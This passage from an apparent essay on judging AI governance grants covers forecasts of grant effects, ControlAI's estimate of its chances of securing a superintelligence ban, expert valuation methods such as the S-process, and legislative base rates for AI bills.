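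The gain per dollar also depends on the size of the grant. ControlAI's first $250,000 raises its forecast chance of success by 15 percentage points, or 6 per $100,000, while the next $750,000 raises it by 16 points, or about 2 per $100,000. On these forecasts, giving ControlAI the whole $1 million would add 0.31 expected successes. Funding AI Safety Camp in full and giving partial grants to ControlAI and six others, for $950,000 in all, would add 0.75.

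For 17 of the 18 applicants, the forecast gain per dollar is higher for the partial grant than for the remaining money, and for AI Safety Camp the two rates are the same. The partial grants account for 21% of the money and 45% of the total gain. For example, $250,000 is a tenth of what the GPAI Policy Lab asked for, but it accounts for almost a third of the gain. Diminishing returns are a plausible explanation, but the same pattern would appear if a forecaster saw all three amounts together and placed its forecast for the middle amount somewhere near the middle of the other two forecasts. Before splitting a budget on this evidence, a funder could ask about each amount in a separate session and check whether the pattern remains.

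Counting expected successes also assumes every success is equally valuable, which is hard to believe. AI Safety Camp succeeds if recognised safety organisations or researchers adopt two pieces of work from its course, whereas ControlAI has to roughly double its list of parliamentary supporters. A full grant to ControlAI is the better buy if its success is worth more than about six and a half times as much as AI Safety Camp's. PauseAI US, another campaign group, would rank above ControlAI if getting ten members of Congress to sign one letter were worth about 1.75 times as much as winning the support of 250 parliamentarians elsewhere. A donor who thinks American law will decide how companies develop AI could easily accept that ratio.

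The measured gain from a grant also depends on where the pass mark is set. FutureSearch estimated that ControlAI already had 120 to 130 signatures that met its rules, and that $250,000 would add another 25 to 45, at a cost of $5,600 to $10,000 each. The grant would have added the same number of signatures whatever the pass mark. But the measured gain would have been close to zero if the mark had been 140, which ControlAI would very probably have reached without the grant, or 1,000, which it would almost certainly have missed even with the grant.

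An easy test probably explains part of Tarbell's result as well. Tarbell needs only two official citations to pass and already has a budget of several million dollars, so its forecast starts at 78% and another $171,000 adds only three points. That gain is little evidence of whether the money would pay for good journalism. Forecasting the expected number of signatures or citations would avoid the arbitrary pass mark and give ControlAI credit if it finished with 249 signatures.

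### How far to trust the forecasts

FutureSearch published reasons with its forecasts, and they include facts a busy donor could miss. The page on which Timaeus, an AI safety research group, sought $589,000 dated from 2024, and the group had since merged into a new organisation that planned to employ 40 to 80 people. The forecast therefore rose by only three points with full funding. ControlAI claimed more than 125 supporters in Britain and more than 30 in Canada. The stricter count of 120 to 130 left out members of devolved legislatures and anyone who had not signed individually. Part of the Canadian total came from a group endorsement by 22 Bloc Québécois members.

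For most applicants, the system's last step was to lower its forecasts slightly, because governments and AI companies are slow to credit outside work. Lowering all three forecasts by the same amount doesn't change the estimated effect of funding. But the system lowered only the fully funded forecast for Transluce, and only the two funded forecasts for the GPAI Policy Lab, which reduces that estimate. It isn't obvious why slowness to credit outside work should matter more when an applicant has a grant.

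FutureSearch also gave Claude Code the same background, outcomes and grant sizes for three of the applicants, and told it to estimate the effect of the decision. The baselines for Transluce were close, at 21% from FutureSearch's forecaster and 25% from Claude Code. For ControlAI, the forecaster's baseline was 39% and Claude Code's was 55%. Claude Code had accepted ControlAI's own supporter counts and described an evaluation of the campaign as independent, although a disclaimer at the top of the evaluation disclosed an overlap between its authors and ControlAI's staff.

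The company's product didn't always do better in the comparison. For the GPAI Policy Lab, Claude Code gave a baseline of 28%, while the product gave 11%, partly because Claude Code found two facts the product had missed: the lab's chief executive sat on a scientific panel advising the EU on its AI Act, and enforcement of the Act's rules for general-purpose AI had just begun. Both could plausibly make a government or company more interested in the lab's work.

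The two systems disagreed about these baselines by 16 and 17 points, while the forecast effect of a full grant to the GPAI Policy Lab was 16 points. Two forecasters can disagree about a group's prospects and still agree about what a grant would add. But the published comparison contains only Claude Code's baselines, so readers can't tell whether the two systems agreed about that.

Nobody contacted the applicants, and FutureSearch warns that its system underweights red flags that hardly affect the chance of meeting the test. For instance, a campaign might collect its signatures but damage relations with the officials who would have to write a law. These forecasts won't resolve until the end of 2028, so the company bases its confidence on the system's record on thousands of other questions.

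### ControlAI's estimate for a ban on superintelligence

ControlAI has also estimated its chances of achieving its ultimate goal, an international ban on developing artificial superintelligence (ASI). *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget* (Miotti, Amadori and Alfour, 2026) puts the chance at about 10% with $50 million a year and about 30% with $500 million a year. Unlike a forecast of signatures, these estimates are about a governance proposal taking effect. However, ControlAI published them in a post asking major donors for money.

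The post explains what the money would buy. With $50 million a year, ControlAI would employ about 18 people to brief members of the US Congress, and would match its current British campaign in every other G7 country and at the EU's institutions. It would spend about $16 million on advertising, enough for between 700 million and 5.3 billion views. With $500 million, it would at least double its American policy staff, hire people with strong political networks, and advertise on the scale of a presidential campaign. It would also give some of that larger budget to other organisations.

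The step from these activities to a 10% chance is much less clear. In a footnote, Miotti and colleagues explain that the probabilities come mostly from gut feeling, and list six barriers they considered:

1. ControlAI keeps a good internal culture while growing extremely fast.
2. Its cautious assumptions hold, such as the number of advert views it gets per dollar.
3. The approach works at around $50 million a year, and donors keep paying if a ban takes longer than a year.
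4. The issue becomes one of the ten most prominent in the United States and two or three other major countries.
5. Governments act on a sound enough understanding of the danger, without confusion in the public debate making their measures ineffective.
6. The major powers, including the United States and China, join and try to enforce the ban worldwide, or the countries that join are strong enough to deter the rest.

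When readers asked for more detail, one of the authors replied that two of them had guessed separately and both came close to 10% and 30%. This author had first estimated the probability of clearing each barrier, assuming that ControlAI had cleared the earlier ones. Worried that adding more steps would lower the answer arbitrarily, the author then abandoned the formal calculation and settled on a gut estimate slightly lower than the original one. The agreement is weak evidence, because the authors work on the same campaign and have much the same information.

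If all six steps were equally likely, each would need a 68% chance to give 10% overall, and an 82% chance to give 30%. A 50% chance at each step would give less than 2%. To raise the total from 10% to 30%, the extra $450 million a year must make some steps much more likely, and it's easier to see how money buys public attention than how it persuades China to join a ban. If the last step had a 50% chance at either budget, the combined chance of the other five would have to rise from 20% to 60%. Miotti and colleagues didn't publish their step-by-step numbers, so readers who doubt one step can't tell how far to lower the total.

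A funder would also need to know the chance of a ban at ControlAI's current budget, including the chance that other groups or governments bring one about themselves. Miotti and colleagues don't give this figure, though they consider ControlAI too poorly funded to have "an actual shot" at a ban. If the figure is close to zero, the first $50 million a year buys nearly 10 percentage points, but if it's already 5%, the same money buys half as much.

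The published figures only allow us to calculate the gain between the two larger budgets, where an extra $450 million a year raises the chance by 20 percentage points, or 0.044 points per million dollars. Ignoring what ControlAI already spends, the first $50 million would add more per dollar if the current chance were below about 7.8%, and could add more than four times as much if it were zero.

Even then, a donor with $1 million couldn't assume that it would buy a fiftieth of the gain. Miotti and colleagues estimate that a real chance requires roughly $50 million, though they think the true figure might be anywhere from $30 million to $80 million. If a smaller campaign has almost no hope, $1 million is useful mainly for helping to attract the rest. These budgets are also yearly, and they expect success "in the next few years". One reader asked whether 10% meant after one year or several.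 If it means after four, the cost is $200 million and the gain per dollar is a quarter of what it first appears.

### The dispute over the estimate

The post's original title was "$50 million a year for a 10% chance to ban ASI", and readers objected to such a precise claim. One thought the authors were enormously overestimating their chances and asked whether they had any record of accurate forecasts. Another complained that they had given no reason to believe 30% rather than 3% or 0.3%, and called the title clickbait.

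Other readers defended the authors. One replied that people in this community routinely use gut-level probabilities to show how confident they are. Another doubted that skill in prediction markets was very relevant to running a charity, and feared that demanding it would favour people who already had the right kind of status. The reader who had asked for a record answered that annual reports would do instead of markets, if they showed that ControlAI had estimated the costs and results of its programmes in numbers beforehand and had usually been right.

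ControlAI changed the title, and the reader who had called it clickbait withdrew a negative vote. One author still defended the estimate, arguing that any model of something as chaotic as public opinion will depend on gut guesses, however structured it is. That's probably true of a worldwide ban, but it doesn't make this guess informative. The objection about 30% and 3% is more serious for a funder, because an error of that size would change the value of the campaign tenfold.

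Some readers asked what extra money would achieve. Roughly one ControlAI employee had met 18 members of Congress in five months, and one reader wondered whether the third, fourth and fifth hires would do as well. ControlAI expected them to do at least as well after the same time in the job, because they would start with tested methods and each supporter makes the next easier to recruit. Its best evidence is from Canada, where one employee with no previous policy experience briefed 89 lawmakers in about half a year.

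FutureSearch was less hopeful about ControlAI's growth, although it forecast signatures rather than a ban. It expected a shortage of local talent to limit the campaign even with full funding, and its forecasts show returns falling sharply after the first $250,000. If ControlAI is right that ordinary recruits can repeat its early results, those forecasts are too low for the larger grant. The Canadian result supports ControlAI's view, but one employee's success doesn't show what a twentieth would achieve, and briefing a lawmaker is much easier than getting a government to negotiate a ban.

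Opponents may also respond to extra funding. When a reader asked whether AI companies would lobby harder against a better-funded ControlAI, its staff replied that the industry was already spending hundreds of millions of dollars and would increase its efforts anyway. Another reader feared that the campaign could persuade governments to race for a powerful weapon, much as warnings about AI had led Elon Musk to help found OpenAI. ControlAI answered that governments spread decisions across many people and should be more cautious than entrepreneurs once they understand the danger. If ControlAI is wrong about this, a larger budget could lower the chance of a ban.

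ControlAI could build the kind of record its critics asked for before anyone knows whether the world will ban superintelligence. Miotti and colleagues predict that with a $50 million budget, ControlAI would increase its base of supporters from about 180,000 email subscribers to 2 million people within a year. Nobody can test that prediction unless ControlAI gets the money, but it could publish similar forecasts for its existing budget, such as how many parliamentarians will sign by the end of 2027.

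## Asking experts for the value of a grant directly

Many governance grants are as hard to forecast as the projects that FutureSearch left out. A grant that pays to train officials or keep a think tank open may help a dozen laws slightly without being decisive for any of them, which leaves no obvious event to forecast. A funder can still compare such grants by asking experts how much one is worth relative to another, instead of asking for probabilities. An expert might say that a year of funding for one think tank does three times as much good as a year of funding for another.

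### Pricing policy in researchers

In 2024 Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, asked readers with experience of AI alignment, and especially of AI grantmaking, to value a list of goods in this way. He received 61 responses and kept 50, rejecting most of the others because the respondents failed a comprehension question.

Because some respondents controlled far more money than others, Alexander asked them to value each item in extra technical alignment researchers rather than dollars. A researcher meant a typical graduate of a training programme such as MATS (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars). One item was $1 million given to a smart grantmaker with good values. The median answer valued this at eight researchers, or $125,000 per researcher. But answers varied widely, and many respondents said that they were very unsure or that the questions were ambiguous. Alexander recommended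 using the results only as a very rough starting point.

The median value of improving US AI policy by "5 percentage points" was about $8.1 million, or the value of 65 researchers. By the same medians, it was worth 13 technical AI academics or 32.5 "good video explainers".

One reader, who admitted to being biased, thought this figure was far too low. The reader noted that the United States can make binding rules for all the leading AI companies and for much of the hardware they need, and that its government spends about $6 trillion a year. The reader thought the respondents had greatly overrated the alignment community relative to the government. Another reader replied that the best AI think tanks were asking for only $2 million to $5 million and seemed fairly influential, so a good grantmaker might well buy a five-point improvement with $8 million.

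If that reply is right, a low dollar price for better policy could mean respondents thought policy was cheap to influence, even if they also thought it very important. But the reply doesn't explain the comparison with researchers and video explainers, as the same reader partly conceded. The $8.1 million is also a ratio of two medians, so it may not match the trade-off any one respondent would have made.

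Readers also disagreed about what a five-point improvement meant. One first read it as making the government 5% more competent at handling extreme risks from AI. This reader thought the government's competence was close to zero, so a 5% increase would be trivial and 32.5 video explainers could easily achieve it.

Alexander's definition was more careful. Respondents had to imagine the range of AI policies the United States might adopt, ordered from worst to best by their own standards. The improvement would move the centre of that range from the 50th percentile to the 55th without changing the spread. When someone pointed this out, the reader agreed that the definition was clearer but would probably still have chosen the video explainers, because policies at those two percentiles didn't seem very different.

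Even with this definition, respondents must decide for themselves how much better a 55th-percentile policy is than a 50th-percentile one. If the value of possible policies follows a bell curve, the gain is about one eighth of a standard deviation. An expert who thinks one standard deviation of better policy would cut the chance of catastrophe by 8 percentage points would value the item at a one-point cut, while an expert who thinks it would cut the chance by 0.8 points would value the item at a tenth of that. Both have understood the question, but a funder who sees only their answers can't tell whether they disagree about the value of better policy or about researchers. The item also doesn't specify a law or date, so it doesn't help a funder decide which campaign to pay for.

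Readers also disagreed about the researcher unit. One pointed out that $100,000, Alexander's rounded price, was four to five times what it cost MATS to add one person to a cohort, which seems to favour expanding MATS. Another objected that the last person admitted is usually weaker than the typical graduate, and that most participants have already spent dozens or hundreds of hours studying at somebody else's expense. The first reader, who knew the programme from the inside, answered that mentors choose people by very different criteria, so an extra place may bring in a new mentor with a strong candidate of their own. Alexander had tried to avoid this dispute over average and marginal value by specifying a typical graduate.

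Respondents still seem to have had fairly consistent views about what matters, though those views may be wrong. A reader who analysed the raw data found that people who valued one kind of policy work highly also tended to value other policy work and think tanks highly, and found similar clusters for outreach and technical research.

### When one person's two answers disagree

In 2022 Nuño Sempere, a researcher at the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute, tested whether experts would give the same valuations when asked in two different ways. Sempere asked six friends and colleagues who knew the AI safety field to value the nine grants of more than $10,000 that Open Philanthropy had made in 2018 to reduce risk from AI. The grants were about four years old, so participants had some idea of how they had turned out. Participants estimated how much good each grant had done compared with what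 would have happened without it. Most spent two to three hours on the whole exercise.

In one method, participants used an app to compare pairs of grants, estimating how many times more valuable one was than the other. They gave each estimate as a range, such as "1 to 10", that they thought had a 90% chance of containing the true ratio. The app then fitted a single scale to all the comparisons, even when they contradicted one another.

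The other method used a tree of comparisons. Participants compared each grant with a reference grant of a similar kind, then compared the reference grants with a larger yardstick, one year of work by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. Some also estimated the value of that year, and one put it at a 0.03% reduction in existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster.

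The two ranges that the same person gave for the same grant often didn't overlap. For example, someone might value a grant at 10 to 100 units by one method and at 500 to 1,000 by the other.

This is strong evidence of overconfidence. If 90% ranges are accurate, one in ten misses the true value. Two methods applied to ten grants produce 20 ranges, so two should miss on average. When the two ranges for a grant don't overlap, at least one must be wrong, so we should see this for no more than about two grants in ten. Sempere also thought the ranges were generally too narrow, since many spanned only a factor of ten.

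Part of the mismatch may have come from how Sempere's software combined the comparisons. It used a geometric mean, which doesn't work when some values are negative, and some participants thought certain grants might have done harm. It was also unclear whether the ranges should cover everything a grant might have achieved or only the participant's uncertainty about its average value. But a funder would face the same problems with any similar tool. One participant was surprised by the totals the software calculated from their own answers.

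Participants then saw their two sets of results side by side and gave a best guess. One of them assigned 71% of the nine grants' total value to a grant for research on the global politics of AI at the University of Oxford. That was more than three times the share of the next best grant.

About a month later, most of the group discussed the grants for an hour and then gave final estimates, which agreed much more closely. For the first grant on the list, all six ranges included the values from 48 to 54, but one ran from 0.1 to 1,000 and would have overlapped with almost any other range. Sempere considered the agreement weak evidence of accuracy because it could have come from shared information or social pressure. Participants had also read the same briefing, which included some of Sempere's opinions.

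A funder who had used only one of the methods would have seen a list of values with no sign of the problem. Funders can easily check how far to trust such a list by asking the same expert in two ways. For important decisions, Sempere recommended slower methods that spell out how a grant is supposed to help.

### How the S-process turns curves into grants

Direct valuation already guides tens of millions of dollars in grants. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) lists Alexander among the twelve people who valued applications for Jaan Tallinn that year. The "S" stands for simulation, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *S-Process for making grant recommendations* credits the design to Andrew Critch, Tallinn, Oliver Habryka and two others. It works like this:

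1. The funder agrees on four to twelve "recommenders" to read the applications.
2. For each applicant, every recommender draws a curve showing how much good the next dollar would do after the applicant has received a given amount.
3. The recommenders meet several times to discuss the applicants, and revise their curves.
4. The funder draws similar curves for the recommenders, showing how valuable it would be to let each of them direct another dollar.
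5. Software uses the funder's curves to share the budget among the recommenders. Each recommender's share then goes, a little at a time, to whichever applicant has the highest remaining value on that person's curves.
6. The funder looks at the result, changes it if necessary, and has the final say.

Suppose the campaigns for the accident-reporting law and the inspection treaty both apply for grants, and a recommender draws these invented curves. The values are in units of good per million dollars.

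| Already received | Value of the next dollar, law campaign | Value of the next dollar, treaty campaign |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | 10 | 6 |
| $200,000 | 8 | 5 |
| $400,000 | 6 | 4 |
| $600,000 | 4 | 3 |
| $800,000 | 2 | 2 |
| $1 million | 0 | 1 |

If this recommender directs $1 million, the first $400,000 goes to the law campaign, because until then its next dollar is worth more than the treaty campaign's. At that point, the next dollar is worth 6 to either campaign. Its value then falls twice as fast for the law campaign as for the treaty campaign, so the treaty campaign gets two of every three remaining dollars. The law campaign ends up with $600,000 and the treaty campaign with $400,000, and another dollar would be worth 4 to either. This split does 6.2 units of good, compared with 5 if all the money went to the law campaign and 3.5 if it all went to the treaty campaign.

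Now suppose the funder gives half the million to a second recommender, who cares only about the treaty and gives it the full $500,000. The first recommender now values another dollar for the treaty at no more than 3.5, and so gives all of the other $500,000 to the law campaign. The first recommender would be recorded as giving the treaty nothing, despite valuing its first dollar at 6. A zero in the results can therefore mean that someone else had already funded the proposal.

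Recommenders don't have to use the same units. If one of them multiplied every curve by ten, they would still fund applicants in the same order. *Lightcone Commons* (Habryka, 2026) describes the method purely in terms of this order. The drawback is that the curves don't show whether even the best applicant is worth funding or the funder should save the money.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) reports $34.33 million in recommended grants. Six recommenders worked on a main track, three on a freedom track and three on a fairness track, though all could fund any applicant. The recommenders often made very different choices. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute received $1.56 million from the freedom track, $46,000 from the main track and nothing from the fairness track. GovAI received $318,000 from the fairness track, $7,000 from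 the freedom track and nothing from the main track. It received another $431,000 from a simulated recommender that averaged everyone's curves.

The fund designed the process to favour applicants that at least one recommender is excited about. This protects unusual projects that only one person understands, but it also favours projects that someone has overrated. If six people misjudge an applicant in different directions, the most enthusiastic of them is probably too optimistic, and that person's money funds the applicant. Recommenders who think a grant is harmful can publicly disown it. At least two did so for Ovelle Bio, which was still recommended for $667,000.

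Matching pledges distort the valuations in another way. GovAI's total included a pledge of $696,000 that paid 25 cents for each dollar raised elsewhere, so GovAI needed about $2.8 million from other donors to claim it all. The algorithm raised the scores of applicants who accepted such pledges, to reflect the outside money. If those donors would have given anyway, the higher score includes money that the fund didn't attract.

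One advantage of curves is that a funder can reuse them for a different budget without asking anyone again. For the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025), staff reran the software with an extra $5 million and then an extra $15 million. SecureBio, which works on preventing pandemics, would get $780,000 of the smaller sum but only $950,000 of the larger one, so the recommenders evidently thought it would soon run out of good uses for money. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which lobbies on AI policy, would get $90,000 of the smaller sum and $840,000 of the larger one. The figures for the extra $15 million are less reliable, because Tallinn's curves covered only the first extra $5 million and staff had to extrapolate the rest.

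Recommenders have little time to draw all these curves. In *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, Mowshowitz (2026) describes taking part in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 round, in which recommenders were supposed to spend 30 hours on more than 200 applications. That is less than nine minutes per application, including meetings. Mowshowitz has always spent longer, sometimes several times as long, but still felt short of time, and writes that the process was "clearly breaking down" under the number of applications. The fund had expected to distribute $20 million to $40 million across its 2026 rounds, so these quick judgments could affect a lot of money.

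Mowshowitz also complains that a single number, the marginal value of a dollar, has to reflect many conflicting considerations, and he sees no way to fix this without making the process even more complex. A recommender might draw a low curve because the policy is bad, the staff are weak or another donor will probably pay. The funder sees the same curve in each case, although the last reason could cease to apply if the other donor dropped out. Lightcone Commons, which uses the same method and has completed its first round, reduces the workload by letting evaluators ignore applications outside their field, but it doesn't require them to split the number into parts.

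### Speed and breadth against checking

Sempere's experiment took 20 to 40 person-hours for nine grants, and the S-process takes far less time per application. To forecast a law's chances at several budgets, someone must first write a careful test of success for each applicant. For a $50,000 grant, that work might cost more than it is worth.

Direct valuation also suits the way funders give. Nearly every grant in the 2025 round was for the general support of an organisation or a project, so funders couldn't judge whether the money was well spent by looking at a single law or treaty. Experts can include in their estimates the value of training people, advice that stops a bad bill, or contacts that become useful in a crisis.

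This breadth may explain why the two approaches can rate the same group so differently. FutureSearch forecast a much smaller gain per dollar for the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism than for AI Safety Camp. In the 2025 round, however, Tarbell received $783,000 across all three tracks, while AI Safety Camp received $200,000, all from the freedom track. Recommenders could reward Tarbell for good journalism that no official document cites. The two exercises took place a year apart and considered different budgets, so neither refutes the other.

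The drawback of asking for a grant's value directly is that nobody can check the answers against events. By contrast, if an expert forecasts that a grant will raise a law's chances from 40% to 60%, the law eventually passes or fails, and over many such forecasts a funder can learn whom to trust, but no event would prove that a grant was worth 65 researchers. One reader of Sempere's results suggested asking experts to predict, before a grant is made, how they will value it some years later. That would expose experts who keep changing their minds, but it would test them only against their own later opinions.

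Breaking an estimate into steps also lets other people find mistakes. Sempere tried this for GovAI, which began at Oxford, assuming a 12% chance that someone builds artificial general intelligence before 2030, a 30% chance that, if so, it is built in Britain, and a 90% chance that, if it is built there, DeepMind builds it. Sempere assumed that GovAI's work would then raise the chance of a good outcome from 50% to 55%, and calculated that this reduced existential risk by 0.081 percentage points. The correct figure is twice that, 0.162 points (0.12 × 0.30 × 0.90 × 0.05 = 0.00162), apparently because Sempere treated a rise of five percentage points as 5% of 50%. Readers can find this mistake because they can check each step, which they couldn't do if Sempere had only judged that a grant had 71% of the total value.

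An explicit model can miss benefits. Another reader trusted the same calculation even less than most rough estimates because it left out what GovAI probably does best, bringing people into the field and training them. An expert valuing the grant directly would include that benefit if they remembered it.

A funder can check each method against the other. On the recommender's curve in the invented example, $1 million for the law campaign is worth 5 units. Suppose the recommender also values the law itself at 20 units. If the money helps only by getting the law passed, it must raise the chance of passage by 25 percentage points. If the recommender, asked separately, estimates a gain of only 5 percentage points, that accounts for 1 unit. The other 4 units must come from something else, such as trained staff or useful contacts, and the funder can ask the recommender what that is.

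## The chance of implementation without new money, and what money changes

An expert who estimates that a grant would raise a law's chances by 5 percentage points could easily have said 1 or 15. A funder can check such estimates against other panels' forecasts, records of how often bills become law, and studies of how much lobbying changes a bill's chances. Almost none of this evidence is about grants for AI governance, and most of it comes from the United States, but it can still help a funder spot an estimate that is far too high or too low.

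### What other panels expected

In January and February 2025, RAND surveyed 24 US experts about 11 kinds of legal and policy measure for preventing AI catastrophes. It used the Delphi method, an anonymous survey run in several rounds, in which panel members usually see the group's earlier answers. *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026) reports that the experts found most of the measures uncertain in both desirability and feasibility. They thought comprehensive federal action was unlikely within five to ten years. They rated voluntary safety standards and incentives to find and disclose risks highest, and mandatory audits, mandatory standards and government restrictions on particular actors lowest.

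By the third round, the experts had become more doubtful that most of the measures were feasible. They may have learned from one another, or the pessimists may have swayed the others. The United States also changed presidents during the survey.

A low ranking is hard to turn into a probability. *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Babwah Brennen, 2026) reports that Illinois legislators passed a bill in 2026 requiring developers of the most advanced models to arrange yearly outside audits. Less than 18 months earlier, RAND's panel had ranked mandatory audits among the least promising measures. The bill doesn't refute the panel, because the panel's answers were more hopeful about the states than about Congress. But a funder who had read "least promising" as "almost impossible" would have wrongly dismissed a campaign in Illinois.

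*Governing rapid technological change* (Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar survey, run in Europe in mid-2024. Of the 203 people invited, 29 answered at least one of the two rounds, only three of them from industry. In the first round, the experts rated statements about the future from 1 to 5 for both probability and desirability. Robust global governance of AI by the end of the decade averaged 4.38 for desirability and 2.91 for probability. New citizen panels on AI in the EU averaged 4.14 and 2.82.

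Ojanen and colleagues' panel rated six developments as more desirable than not, and all six scored lower for probability than for desirability. These averages support a weaker claim than the paper's conclusion that the most desirable policies are among those experts consider least feasible. Of the six, severe safety restrictions on larger models scored lowest for both desirability (3.33) and probability (2.68). A funder also can't convert 2.68 into a percentage, because an expert who ticks "neutral" may mean 50%, 20% or "no idea".

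In 2023, Metaculus held a workshop with the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, that produced forecasts as percentages. *AI Risk & Policy Forecasts from Metaculus & FLI's AI Pathways Workshop* (Aldred, 2023) gives the medians, but on average only five or six of the roughly 20 participants answered each question.

| Policy | Deadline | Forecast in May 2023 | Position in late 2026 |
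|---|---|---|---|
| US restrictions on language models calling their own programming interface (API) | 2027 | 7% | No sign of a federal law |
| US limits on computing power | 2027 | 15% | No sign of a federal law |
| Compulsory reporting of large training runs | 2026 | 15% | In force for a time, then revoked |
| Compulsory firmware that tracks how chips are used | 2028 | 7% | Open |
| US–China treaty on transparency over large training runs | 2030 | 16% | Open |

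The API restriction was meant to stop AI agents from improving themselves by calling copies of the same model. Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), a law firm's selective list, includes neither this restriction nor a limit on computing power among enacted laws. In August 2026, the only enacted law it listed was the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which deals with intimate images published without consent.

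In October 2023, five months after the workshop's results appeared, President Biden signed an executive order that required companies to report training runs above a certain size. President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Whether the reporting requirement, forecast at 15%, was implemented therefore depends on whether it had to last. An expert who thinks only about bills in Congress will miss executive orders, which can be much faster than legislation and much easier to reverse.

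The participants also gave a 5% chance that the API restriction and export controls on language models would both be in place by 2027. Since they gave the API restriction a 7% chance, this implies a 71% chance of export controls if the API restriction came in (5 ÷ 7). They evidently imagined a wave of regulation that would bring in several policies at once. A funder with grants for both can expect them to succeed or fail together.

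An accident could set off such a wave. The workshop put the chance of US limits on computing power by 2025 at 30% if a "moderate catastrophe" happened first and 10% otherwise. It defined the term loosely, as any disaster that made a senior official of a major power voice concern in public. If an expert gives such an event a 50% chance of happening before the deadline, the baseline is 20%. A grant's effect may also depend on whether an accident happens. If having a bill drafted and ready adds 1 percentage point without an accident and 9 after one, the grant adds 5 points overall, 4.5 of them from the case where an accident happens.

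The newest panel considered a broader outcome, whether deliberate pacing would delay AI that is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Macroscopic Ventures, one of the field's larger funders, commissioned the forecasts from the Swift Centre. The forecasters estimated a 19% chance of a delay of a year or more, counting both government orders and voluntary slowdowns (Oscar, *Expert forecasters estimate a 19% chance of deliberate pacing delaying TED-AI*).

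Four of the forecasters gave a 25–30% chance that government orders would cause at least a month's delay, and the other four gave 55–70%. The average, about 45%, matches none of their forecasts. The lower group tended to expect such AI sooner, which leaves governments less time to act. A funder with a firm view about when it will arrive should therefore give more weight to the forecasters who share that view. Forecasts of the chance that a one-year delay would stretch to two also varied widely, from 17% to 80%. Much of that disagreement was about how quickly China would catch up and whether the two countries could strike a deal.

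The 19% isn't a baseline for any particular law, because a pacing law could take effect without delaying anything, and companies could slow down without a law. The panel thought state governments were more likely than the federal government to attempt pacing, but less able to cause a long delay.

A forecast of what will happen also differs from a baseline because it includes the chance that the funder will pay. Suppose a law has a 40% chance without a funder's $1 million and a 60% chance with it, and forecasters think the funder is 70% likely to give. Their forecast will be 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 40% = 54%. If the funder uses 54% as its baseline, the grant will appear to add 6 percentage points instead of 20. The error is tiny for a small donor but could be serious for one as large as Coefficient Giving.

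### How often bills become law

Members of the 118th Congress (January 2023 to January 2025) introduced 19,316 bills, according to Rogers (2025). Legis1, which tracks Congress, counts 274 that became law, or 1.4%. Rogers gives a success rate of 3.3%, but that is for 636 bills that "passed", more than twice as many as became law. An expert who looks up a base rate has to check whether it measures bills that passed or bills that became law.

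The current Congress had enacted 79 of 14,273 measures by March 2026, according to the local news site TribLive. That is about 0.6%, but the share will probably rise, since Congress usually passes many of its laws in the last months of its term. Legis1's *This Week in AI on Capitol Hill* counted 145 AI bills by February, one of which had passed.

AI bills become law much more often in the states. MultiState's *2025 State of State AI Policy* records 1,208 bills and 144 laws in 2025, up from 634 bills and 99 laws in 2024. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI* counts only bills that could affect how companies develop or use AI. It found 210 in 2025, of which 20 had become law or cleared the legislature. For 2026, Babwah Brennen counts more than 100 bills on companion chatbots and 14 laws by 1 July.

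| Comparison group | Enacted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All federal bills, 118th Congress | 274 of 19,316 | 1.4% |
| Federal AI bills, January 2025 to February 2026 | 1 of 145 | 0.7% |
| State AI bills, 2024 | 99 of 634 | 15.6% |
| State AI bills, 2025 | 144 of 1,208 | 11.9% |
| State bills affecting private-sector AI, 2025 | 20 of 210 | 9.5% |
| State companion chatbot bills, 2026 to 1 July | 14 of more than 100 | Under 14% |

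For a state law on accident reporting, the 9.5% is the best starting point in the table, though most state AI laws require much less of developers. Of the 144 enacted in 2025, 67 dealt with deepfakes, 27 contained no mandates, and only 28 imposed specific duties on companies that develop or deploy AI. Bills on the safety of frontier models (the most advanced ones) are an even closer comparison. California and New York enacted such laws in 2025, and both require developers to report serious safety incidents to regulators. According to Babwah Brennen, only "a handful" of states took up similar bills in 2026, and by July only Illinois was about to enact one. If a handful means six, the rate is 17%, and one more law would double it.

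A bill's chance of passing may depend more on the state than on the subject. FiscalNote's *2025 State Sessions Recap* reports that Colorado enacted 74% of all its bills in 2025 and Massachusetts 0.1%, although Massachusetts was still in session. AEI's *More than 1000 AI bills later, here's what states are actually doing* found that Texas enacted more than a quarter of its 41 AI bills, whereas New York passed relatively few of its 76.

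Political conditions also change from year to year. By 1 July 2026, 29 states had enacted AI laws that year, down from 39 by the same date in 2025. Babwah Brennen suspects that this was partly due to federal pressure, because the Trump administration had threatened to sue states over their AI laws and withhold broadband money. But the number of laws fell only from 121 to 109, and the number of states enacting companion chatbot laws rose from two to 14. Trump's order had named child safety as a subject states could still regulate.

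These figures count bills, but a funder wants to know a proposal's chance of success. The TAKE IT DOWN Act had one bill number in the House and another in the Senate, so a proposal that succeeded this way would have a 50% success rate when counted by bill. Legislators also reintroduce failed bills and fold them into larger ones. A proposal with a 9.5% chance in each of two yearly sessions has an 18% chance overall if the sessions are independent (1 − 0.905²). The overall chance is lower if the same committee chair is likely to block it both times.

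A base rate also reflects past campaign funding, since many of the bills had paid campaigners. If a proposal would have no campaign without the grant, its baseline should probably be lower than the base rate.

### What lobbying has changed

Lobbyists choose which bills to work on, and funders choose which grants to make, so comparing well-funded bills with neglected ones can make money look more or less powerful than it is.

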